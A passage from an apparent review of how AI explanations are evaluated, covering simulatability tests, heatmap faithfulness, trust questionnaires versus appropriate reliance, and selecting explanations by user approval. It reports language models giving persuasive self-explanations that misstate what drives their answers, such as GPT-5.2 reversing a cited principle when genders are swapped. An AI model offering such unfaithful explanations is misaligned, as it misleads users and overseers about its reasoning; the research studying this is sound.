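| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 76 | 28/80 = 0.35 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 11 | −1/20 = −0.05 |

The unadjusted gain is 0.27, or 27 correct predictions in 100, and the adjusted score is (0.35 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.15. The adjustment stops the larger group from dominating the result, but it doesn't completely remove the effect of leakage, because an explanation that merely repeats the output still raises the gain in the leaking group.

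The adjustment made a large difference on a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The observer, a language model, predicted 92.3% of one system's answers when given explanations that the system had produced after answering. With explanations that people had written for their own answers, it predicted 90.1%. On the adjusted score, the gain was 14.7 points for the human explanations and −1.3 for the system's.

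Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for these questions leaked, so leakage isn't a sign of a bad explanation. For example, a person explaining why a marathon runner who pushes too hard might be prone to exhaustion would naturally mention exhaustion.

The researchers also asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 and analysed 902 ratings. The ratings had little relation to the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, but explanations that did so were rated only about a quarter of a point higher. People may find an explanation more convincing when it clearly arrives at the answer. If so, satisfaction ratings would partly measure leakage, which the adjusted score was designed to limit.

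### Heatmaps that were 100, 85, 70 and 55% correct

Baer and colleagues came closer than the studies of empty or false explanations to testing whether ratings fall when an explanation becomes less faithful but otherwise stays the same. They showed 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B. Each line had a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) hidden among random bumps of about the same size. A heatmap showed which part of the line the decision depended on, but not whether that part was a peak or a valley, so participants had to work out the rule from the line itself.

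The researchers made the heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlighted area sideways. The four groups had heatmaps with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area on the part that mattered, and any remainder on an uninformative stretch beside it. The heatmaps had the same colours and amount of noise at every level, so a less correct one didn't look strange the way a box around some grass does.

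Participants made 20 practice predictions and learned after each one what the AI had decided. They then made 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .500.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Average accuracy | Correct answers out of 20 | People who described the real pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 13.8 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 12.5 | 17 |
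| 70% | 50 | .544 | 10.9 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 10.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a fall of .148 to a rise of .017. Accuracy differed little between 70% and 55%, probably because people at 70% were already close to guessing.

The averages combine very different individual scores. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right, while many of the others did no better than chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

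Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Among those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. If the two lower groups are combined, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The ratings therefore varied with faithfulness, even though participants could not check the heatmaps directly.

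However, the ratings fell much less than accuracy did. Average accuracy was .190 above chance with fully correct heatmaps and .044 and .025 above chance at the two lowest levels, a fall of more than three-quarters. Agreement fell by about a third. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of numbers, but nearly four in ten people at the lower levels felt they understood an AI they could barely predict. A researcher who saw only that agreement rate could not tell that the heatmaps were poor.

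The ratings may have fallen because participants noticed their own mistakes. They could see from the feedback during practice how often they were right, and someone who kept failing would have good reason to doubt that she understood the AI. The school and pension studies described earlier also collected ratings after people had used a system, but here the feedback was about the AI's decisions, so it gave participants information about whether the heatmaps were leading them to the right part of the line. A questionnaire given to people who had only looked at the heatmaps might have been less sensitive.

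Baer and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher ratings predicted better. With fully correct heatmaps, the correlations between the five ratings and accuracy ranged from .28 to .43. At the other levels of correctness, most were close to zero. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another, at .65 to .83, so they seem to have measured one general impression.

The near-zero correlations at 70% and 55% are weak evidence that ratings are unrelated to predictive ability. If everyone had guessed, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about .11 in the scores, and the actual standard deviations were .131 and .125. Most of the differences between people were therefore luck, which no rating could have predicted. The 85% group is more informative because some people in it did predict well, and most of the ratings still had almost no relation to accuracy. However, with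 51 people, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

Every participant saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether the 55% heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. The study also didn't use an AI. The researchers built the lines and the decisions from a known rule, which let them set correctness exactly. Explanations of real AI systems may fail in ways that are easier or harder to notice than a highlight in slightly the wrong place.

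### Why people feel that they understand

People often feel they understand things they can't explain. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying. Michael Chromik and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2021 among people without technical training who had seen feature attributions for an AI's decisions. These participants felt they understood less once the researchers examined their understanding.

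This suggests that the timing of a questionnaire matters. An applicant who has just read the income letter will probably report that she understands the bank's model. If someone first asked her what the model would decide for a neighbour on £60,000, she might notice that she wasn't sure. But she might instead answer confidently and wrongly, and her rating would then stay high until she found out what the model decided.

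Ratings can also differ between two explanations that are both true. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed 127 people a simulated app that predicted whether someone had drunk too much to drive legally. The app used a standard formula based on weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether the person had eaten. After each of 40 practice predictions, participants learned the app's decision and read one of three texts:

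- a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"
- a counterfactual explanation, for example that 3 units rather than 4 would have kept John under the limit
- a plain statement that John was over the limit.

They then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations, and rated their satisfaction and trust on Hoffman and colleagues' scales.

| Text | Accuracy across both phases | Satisfaction (total) | Trust (total) |
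|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | .636 | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | .614 | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Plain statement | .590 | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group got about two more answers right out of 40 than the group that read plain statements, a significant difference. It was not significantly more accurate than the causal group, but it was much more satisfied and trusting. Warren and colleagues describe this as a dissociation between what people could do and how they felt. They worry that some explanations could make users feel better about a system without teaching them anything.

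Their own results give only limited support to this worry. The explanation people liked best also had the highest accuracy, and the study was probably too small to rule out a real difference between the counterfactual and causal groups. The preference is also reasonable, because the counterfactual text shows where the limit is, while the causal text adds very little to the decision.

The plain statement, which gives no reason, scored about 3.2 per item on a five-point scale of explanation satisfaction. That is slightly above neutral and higher than the causal explanation, though not significantly higher. Participants' ratings clearly didn't reflect the absence of an explanation as a serious fault.

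### Predicting language models from their own explanations

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which makes counterfactual tests easy to set up. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is correct.

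They call this property counterfactual simulatability. To measure it, they had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and the researchers compared these answers with what the model actually said. The main score is precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}].$$

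$C^*$ is the set of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 0.83.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80% precision on yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge. In one case, GPT-4 said it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. The explanation is sensible, but GPT-4 then said pork belly would not be hard to find there.

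Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was. When they compared four explanations of the same question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, or 0.021 when calculated from ranks). Different people's plausibility ratings of the same explanations correlated at about 0.38, so the raters agreed to some extent on what was plausible. The near-zero correlation between plausibility and precision is fairly direct evidence that choosing the most convincing of several explanations doesn't help a reader predict the model. But each precision score depended on only a few questions, and the resulting noise would weaken any correlation.

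Precision has no baseline, so an 80% score doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. Hong and Roth (2026) added a baseline in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Twenty-eight people saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose only from .614 to .634.

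This is probably the clearest demonstration with language models that people can feel they understand a model much better without predicting it much better. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time. In the free-text answers, Hong and Roth found explanations that were "persuasive but not diagnostic". In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that it would call police work dangerous. The participant's earlier guess, made without the explanation, had been right.

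Their paper concludes that explanations help people predict the model, which seems too optimistic for a gain of two correct answers in every hundred. Language models playing the participant's role improved much more, by about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Gains for simulated readers may therefore be a poor guide to gains for human ones.

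The largest recent study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used only simulated readers. It tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a patient's details. Five other language models acted as readers and predicted each model's answers to related questions, which came from real records that differed from the original in no more than two details. Seeing the explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain. For the models that the paper reports individually, about 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction.

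In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A person who found the principle reasonable could have rated the first explanation highly and would have had no reason to expect the second decision.

The same study also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 points. The researchers interpret the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of their own decisions. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained even though the substitute explanations came from models with no access to the original model's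 computation. Any sensible account of the task would probably provide much of the benefit, since most models decide in roughly sensible ways. Plausible explanations can therefore score well on prediction tests too, at least when the model behaves as a reader would expect.

The results are worse for behaviour that readers wouldn't expect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended requests. Explanations from two ordinary models did not help five simulated readers. After training, the models' explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour.

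### What a prediction score can miss

People can predict a model well and still be wrong about how it works. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the decisions from fully correct heatmaps. Twelve of them described the real pattern, nine described a different one, and two reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, which is common with shapes. Others may have found a different cue that worked well enough, as the income rule does for ordinary loan applicants.

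The choice of test questions also affects the result. In Hong and Roth's study, accuracy without explanations ranged from .36 for questions that reversed an assumption to .82 for questions that changed a word such as "all" to "some". If a researcher used only the easier kind, explanations could improve accuracy only a little.

A low score is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the explanation was false, that it was too hard to use or that the model was inconsistent. Researchers have to examine the model to find out which. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's weights describe it perfectly, but nobody could use them to predict its answers. Even with the fully correct heatmaps, 28 of 51 people scored below 80%, and some participants described only the coloured areas and never mentioned the line underneath. A model that answers the same question differently on different occasions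 is also harder to predict. People who score highly still don't necessarily make better decisions with the model's help.

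## Does reported trust go with relying on the system at the right times?

A loan officer who can predict the bank's model still has to decide when to follow it. Researchers often use a trust questionnaire instead of measuring these decisions, assuming that people who trust a system will also use it well. But people can trust a system without relying on it, and vice versa. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who doesn't trust her bank adviser but decides that following the advice is her best option. According to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), earlier studies have found that people also accept AI advice despite reservations about the system.

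Even if trust and reliance always rose together, the increase would be an improvement only if the system deserved it.

### Trust that the system deserves

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is the system's ability to do what the user trusts it to do. The paper calls what the user trusts the system to do a contract. An officer might trust the loan model to predict defaults but not to decide on lawful grounds, and a single trust score would combine the two judgments.

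In their terms, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the user's trust would change if the system got better or worse. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a system for its polished interface. She will often be right, because a large budget tends to pay for both a good interface and a good model. But her trust would stay the same if somebody broke the model, so it is unwarranted even while the model works.

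Trust based on the false income letter fails this test. Suppose the letter leads an officer to trust the model to reject people for sound financial reasons. If the bank replaced the model with one that really did use income, the letter and her trust would stay the same. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust based on a model's reasoning requires the user to understand its true reasoning, and that reasoning to match her idea of good reasoning. She can't learn the true reasoning from an unfaithful explanation. A good track record can also warrant trust, without any explanation.

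A low score can also be the right result, if users distrust a model because it can't do its job. So nobody can tell whether an average of 5.5 out of 7 is good or bad without examining the system. Jacovi and colleagues say that asking users whether they trust a model can't separate warranted from unwarranted trust. They suggest measuring trust, changing how well the model works, and measuring trust again. Scharowski and colleagues did something close to this when they showed participants videos of working and failing systems, and trust fell sharply when the failures were obvious.

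Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires some risk to the user, so asking people whether they trust a system on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. This is a problem for most of the experiments below. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, for example, a wrong answer cost a participant only a 12-cent bonus.

### Two ratios

To measure whether people rely on a system at the right times, Schemmer and colleagues ask them to decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the AI's advice. Without the first answer, a researcher can't tell whether a correct final answer came from following good advice or from what the person would have done anyway. They leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

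$$\mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice after a wrong first answer}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice}}$$

$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

The names stand for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always relied on the system at the right times would score 1 on both.

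Suppose the officer and the model disagree on 50 applications. The model is right on 30 of them and the officer on 20.

| | Model right, officer's first answer wrong | Model wrong, officer's first answer right |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the model | 24 | 12 |
| She keeps her own answer | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

Her RAIR is 24/30, or 0.8, and her RSR is 8/20, or 0.4. She follows 36 of the 50 recommendations she initially disagreed with, so she would probably report high trust. A researcher who saw only that trust score would call the system a success. Her RSR shows that she gave up a correct answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the model was wrong.

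Her results are still better than they look from the second ratio alone. With the model's help she gets 32 of the 50 right, compared with 20 by herself and 30 for the model. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" overall if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Her reliance meets that definition, assuming she doesn't change her mind where she and the model agreed. A bank's satisfaction with her should also depend on what the 12 new mistakes cost, which neither ratio measures.

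### How trust ratings relate to behaviour

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI that classified 86% of reviews correctly gave them advice, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Some participants also saw the words that had influenced the AI, highlighted using LIME.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
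|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlights made people more willing to accept correct advice, although the result was only just significant (p = 0.05). They did not significantly change how often people resisted wrong advice. Reported trust hardly differed between the groups, so a researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the highlights did nothing.

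Trust did differ between individuals, and people who trusted the AI more followed more of its advice, both correct and wrong. With each extra point of trust, people switched to correct advice about 6 percentage points more often and resisted wrong advice about 5 percentage points less often. The paper labels these coefficients as standardized, but they match the raw differences between its groups.

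Half the advice in this experiment was wrong, so the gains and losses from higher trust would roughly cancel out. On ordinary reviews, where the AI is right 86% of the time, the same people would probably have benefited from trusting it more. A researcher could therefore find that higher trust improves accuracy, reduces it or makes no difference, depending on which cases she chose.

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, found the same pattern in a hiring task. In the study, 218 people read six CVs and rated each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 while they could see a system's rating. For three applicants, the system's rating matched an assessment by graduate students in organizational psychology. For the other three, it was 40% too low. Participants reported their trust after each decision.

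People who reported more trust stayed closer to the system's ratings, whether or not the ratings were accurate. The correlation between trust and distance from the rating was −0.49 when the ratings were accurate and −0.57 when they were not. So reported trust did not go with relying on the system at the right times, which would have meant staying close to the accurate ratings and moving away from the inaccurate ones.

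Participants' trust partly reflected the system's accuracy in this study, falling from 2.97 to 2.53 on a five-point scale when the ratings became inaccurate. Participants also moved further from the inaccurate ratings, by an average of 27 points compared with 15 for the accurate ones. But each participant reported her trust just after making her own assessment, so disagreeing with the system may have lowered her trust, rather than lower trust leading her to disagree.

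*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendation. This moderate correlation accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Those who reported relying on the AI more also used its explanations more often (r = 0.26), while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. The 0.425 correlation covers following advice in general, so it doesn't show whether people followed the advice when it was right.

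### How often people follow advice, and which advice they follow

A weakness of the two ratios is that they score each decision by how it turned out. If the model is right in 90% of its disagreements with the officer, and nothing in the applications shows which 10% it gets wrong, the sensible policy is to follow it every time. She would then score 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, and would look badly over-reliant even though she could not have done better. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can pick out random errors.

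Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}],$$

which is the probability that the final decision $a$ matches the AI's recommendation $y^{AI}$, given that the recommendation differs from the person's own answer $y^H$. For the officer in the table, it is 36/50, or 0.72. They then ask how much of her lost accuracy comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and how much comes from following it in the wrong cases.

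Assume that the 50 applications contain enough information to show which of the two is right each time:

| | Recommendations followed | Right decisions out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always following the model | 50 | 30 |
| The officer | 36 | 32 |
| An ideal decision-maker who must follow 36 | 36 | 44 |
| An ideal decision-maker | 30 | 50 |

The framework measures losses in units of 20 decisions, the difference between the best possible result and the better of the two simple policies (always following the model or never following it). An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the model 36 times would accept all 30 correct recommendations and 6 wrong ones, and so get 44 decisions right. The officer's reliance loss is (50 − 44)/20, or 0.3. Her discrimination loss, which comes from following the model in the wrong cases, is (44 − 32)/20, or 0.6.

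A trust score could at best show how often an officer follows the model. Two officers who each followed it 36 times might report the same trust, even if one made 32 right decisions and the other 44. Most of the first officer's loss comes from poor discrimination between the model's right and wrong answers, so persuading her to trust the model a little less would address only the smaller part of that loss.

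This seems to have happened in an experiment that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. They gave people multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, along with recommendations from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Some people saw only the recommendation. Others also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer, explanations of its top two answers, or a version that switched between explaining one answer and explaining two.

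According to Guo and colleagues, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people accept the advice too readily, which would lead them to accept both right and wrong answers more often.

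Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that people had followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. However, this accounted for very little of the lost accuracy. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce it. (The main calculation treats the ideal decision-maker as knowing which answer is right in each case, which exaggerates what anyone could achieve. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method.)

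### Plates of food

If trust scores are a poor guide to decisions, a researcher could use the prediction tests from the previous section instead. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether ratings or predictions would identify the kind of explanation that leads to better decisions.

Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI considered similar. The other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. When the AI was wrong, the explanation contained evidence of the mistake. In one case, the similar plates showed that it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries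 with barbecue sauce.

In the first experiment, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people made the judgement themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. Another 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
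|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people were predicting the AI's answers, they trusted and preferred the photographs, but the experiment found no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation. In the decision experiment, people trusted and preferred the list, even though they were much better at rejecting the AI's mistakes when they saw photographs. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

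They conclude that neither prediction tasks nor ratings of trust and preference reliably forecast performance in real decisions. The reversal in preference is good evidence that ratings from one task may not apply to another. The evidence about performance is narrower, because it depends on the quarter of plates that the AI got wrong. Over all the plates, accuracy was about 74% with photographs and 73% with lists, not a significant difference, so a researcher who used the prediction test to forecast overall accuracy would have been right.

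Higher trust also went with better performance in one comparison. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendations (3.56 compared with 3.17), and they made more correct decisions (74% compared with 68%). An experiment with two kinds of explanation can show that people sometimes give the wrong one higher ratings, but it can't show how often this happens. Where a missed error could cause serious harm, as in a hospital, the last row of the table probably matters more than overall accuracy.

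Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, but someone judging the food can just accept the recommendation. People in the prediction test found the lists more demanding than the photographs. The researchers suspect that people making decisions accepted the recommendation to avoid working through the list, and may have thought the AI more competent because its explanations were harder.

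A follow-up study fits this account. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction test. Thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, asking people to think aloud, a common method of studying how they use explanations, also changes how they use them.

### Do explanations help people follow the right advice?

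The evidence is mixed. Schemmer and colleagues summarised ten results from five papers on how different kinds of explanation affected appropriate reliance. Three were positive, three were negative and four showed no effect. Results varied even within one broad kind of explanation, which shows the features that mattered for a single decision. Two of those results were positive, two were negative and one showed no effect.

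Examples have also had conflicting effects. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations. But they were less likely than people who saw no explanation to keep a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. The confidence intervals were wide, and the one for the second effect ran from 1.0% to 24.6%. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, however, examples helped people reject wrong advice. One possible reason is that some examples make the AI's error easy to see, such as a photograph of sweet potato fries next to a plate of churros, while many others would look reasonable whether the AI was right or wrong.

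*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in words increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the AI's advice was broken down into parts. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If people become more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, their overall score for appropriate reliance rises whenever most of the advice in a study is right.

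In Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring study, the half of participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the system's inaccurate ratings than those who didn't. The explanations made little difference when the ratings were accurate. Each explanation was a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the rating. The researchers lowered the bars along with the inaccurate ratings, so a careful reader could have found the mistake. For example, one chart showed the final grade counting strongly against an applicant whose CV gave an above-average grade.

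This harm did not show up in the trust questionnaire. Reported trust was almost the same in both groups (its correlation with seeing charts was −0.04), although people with charts reported understanding the system better (3.04 compared with 2.58 on a five-point scale). Hunsicker and colleagues had planned to test a different idea, that charts would make errors more surprising, and found no support for it. The harmful effect is a reason for concern more than a firm result, because it came from an exploratory analysis and the paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for it, while the reported F of 7.40 implies about 0.007.

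If explanations mostly make people more likely to accept a system's advice, whether they help depends on how much people trusted the system beforehand. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that this would stop users from ignoring good advice without leading them to accept as much bad advice as they would if they always saw such explanations.

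### Can reliance reveal a false explanation?

Measures of appropriate reliance can show whether people rely on the system at the right times, which questionnaires can't, but they don't measure faithfulness. Researchers calculate the two ratios from the person's first answer, the AI's advice, the person's final answer and the correct answer, none of which shows how the model reached its advice. Officers at the two banks that gave the same decisions and explanations for 20 applications would have the same ratios on average, even though only one bank's explanations were true.

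An unfaithful explanation can even improve reliance. Suppose that everyone who earns under £25,000 would default on the loan and everyone else would repay it. The first bank's model, which rejects everyone from one district, would be wrong about 60 of its 1,000 applicants. It would reject 20 higher earners who would have repaid and accept 40 low earners who would default.

Now suppose the bank explains every rejection with "income too low" and every acceptance with "income high enough". Both explanations are false, because the model ignores income. But an officer can see that something is wrong when she reads "income too low" next to a salary of £40,000, or "income high enough" next to £18,000. If she looks at the salary each time and acts on it, she will catch all 60 mistakes.

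The true explanation would help her less. She can confirm that an applicant lives in the district, but that doesn't show whether this applicant will repay. Postcode is also a fairly good predictor, since 180 of the district's 200 applicants would default, compared with 40 of the 800 others. An officer who knew this could reasonably accept the model's advice every time, even though it would be wrong in 60 cases.

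Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations improve decisions mainly to the extent that they let the user verify the AI's answer. For example, if a language model answers a question about a long contract and cites clause 14, the user can read the clause and check the answer. She can do this even if the model found clause 14 only after it had produced the answer. Faithfulness and verifiability are different properties, and an explanation can have either one without the other.

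An explanation that people could check may still not help them. In the hiring study, the bar charts disagreed with the CVs when the system was wrong, so participants could have caught the errors by comparing the two. The charts were also consistent with the ratings they explained, as a faithful explanation would be, although the system was simulated and there was no real computation to describe. People still followed the bad ratings more closely. Checking takes effort, and an explanation can make people feel that it's unnecessary.

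In an older experiment, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with different kinds of help from an AI, including randomly generated heatmaps that were deliberately unrelated to the model. According to Guo and colleagues, the kinds of help ranked in the same order for accuracy and for how often people accepted the advice. From lowest to highest, the order was the AI's prediction alone, the prediction with a random heatmap, with examples, with a real heatmap, and with a statement of the AI's accuracy.

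Random heatmaps ranked below real ones, so the measures partly reflected the quality of the explanation. But they ranked above no explanation, which would make a meaningless explanation look useful. Guo and colleagues point out that the AI was consistently better than people at this task. Almost any explanation that made people accept more of the AI's advice would therefore have improved their accuracy, whether or not the explanation was true.

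The statement of accuracy came first, although it didn't explain any decision. In the reanalysis, it was better than real heatmaps at helping people choose which advice to follow. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to show when the AI is likely to be right, instead of only describing how it decides, as LIME and SHAP do. This is sensible advice for improving decisions, but it wouldn't help the rejected applicant, who needs to know why the bank turned her down.

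Trust questionnaires can't show whether people follow the system when they should. Measuring reliance can, but it doesn't replace examining the model. A bank that chose its explanations by how well officers' decisions turned out could choose the false income letter. Its officers could then make good decisions but give applicants and regulators the wrong reason for them.

The measures also need more validation. The 2026 review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes three main approaches to measuring appropriate reliance and finds little research on whether they agree or are valid in different fields. Asking people for an answer before they see the advice changes the task, because having already answered may make them less willing to take advice. Schemmer and colleagues think this could explain why their participants accepted so little of the correct advice. The ratios also require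 the researcher to know the right answer, and there may not be one for the personal and moral advice studied in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*.

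## What happens when explanations are chosen or trained by approval?

A bank could also use people's ratings to choose which explanations to put in its letters to applicants. If people rate an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one, applicants will receive the unfaithful one.

Suppose the bank can choose among five explanation methods. Applicants have rated how convincing each one is on a scale from 1 to 5, and an auditor with access to the model has scored each one's faithfulness from 0 to 100. The table shows three invented cases, with the same five faithfulness scores in different orders.

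| Method | Average rating | Faithfulness if the two agree | Faithfulness if they are unrelated | Faithfulness if they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 4.0 | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 3.5 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 3.0 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| E | 2.5 | 40 | 70 | 80 |

The bank picks method A each time because applicants rate it highest. If ratings and faithfulness agree, A is the most faithful method, and if they conflict, it is the least faithful. If they are unrelated, A could have any of the five faithfulness scores. Its score here is 50, but over many such choices the methods the bank picked would average 60, the same as if it had picked at random.

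The size of the choice also matters. If ratings and faithfulness follow a joint normal distribution, the expected faithfulness of the best rated of $n$ explanations is

$$E[F_{top}] = \mu_F + r\,\sigma_F\,m_n.$$

Here $\mu_F$ and $\sigma_F$ are the mean and standard deviation of faithfulness, $r$ is its correlation with the ratings, and $m_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five draws and 1.77 for sixteen. With a mean of 60, a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of −0.3, the best rated of five explanations would have an expected faithfulness of 54.8, and the best rated of sixteen 52.1. Even a mildly negative correlation lowers expected faithfulness more when there are more explanations to choose from.

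How ratings relate to faithfulness varies between explanations. When Chen and colleagues compared four explanations of the same question, plausibility had almost no correlation with how well readers could predict the model. Baer and colleagues found some agreement, since fewer people felt they understood the AI when its heatmaps were less correct. The clearest conflict is in the bail study, where the true explanation revealed something that readers objected to. Ratings and faithfulness are probably unrelated or weakly related for ordinary explanations, and conflict when the truth would put readers off, as with the bank that rejects people by postcode.

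### Reasons that sound human

Some researchers have openly designed explanations to sound like a person's. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining a program's behaviour as if a human had performed it. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river.

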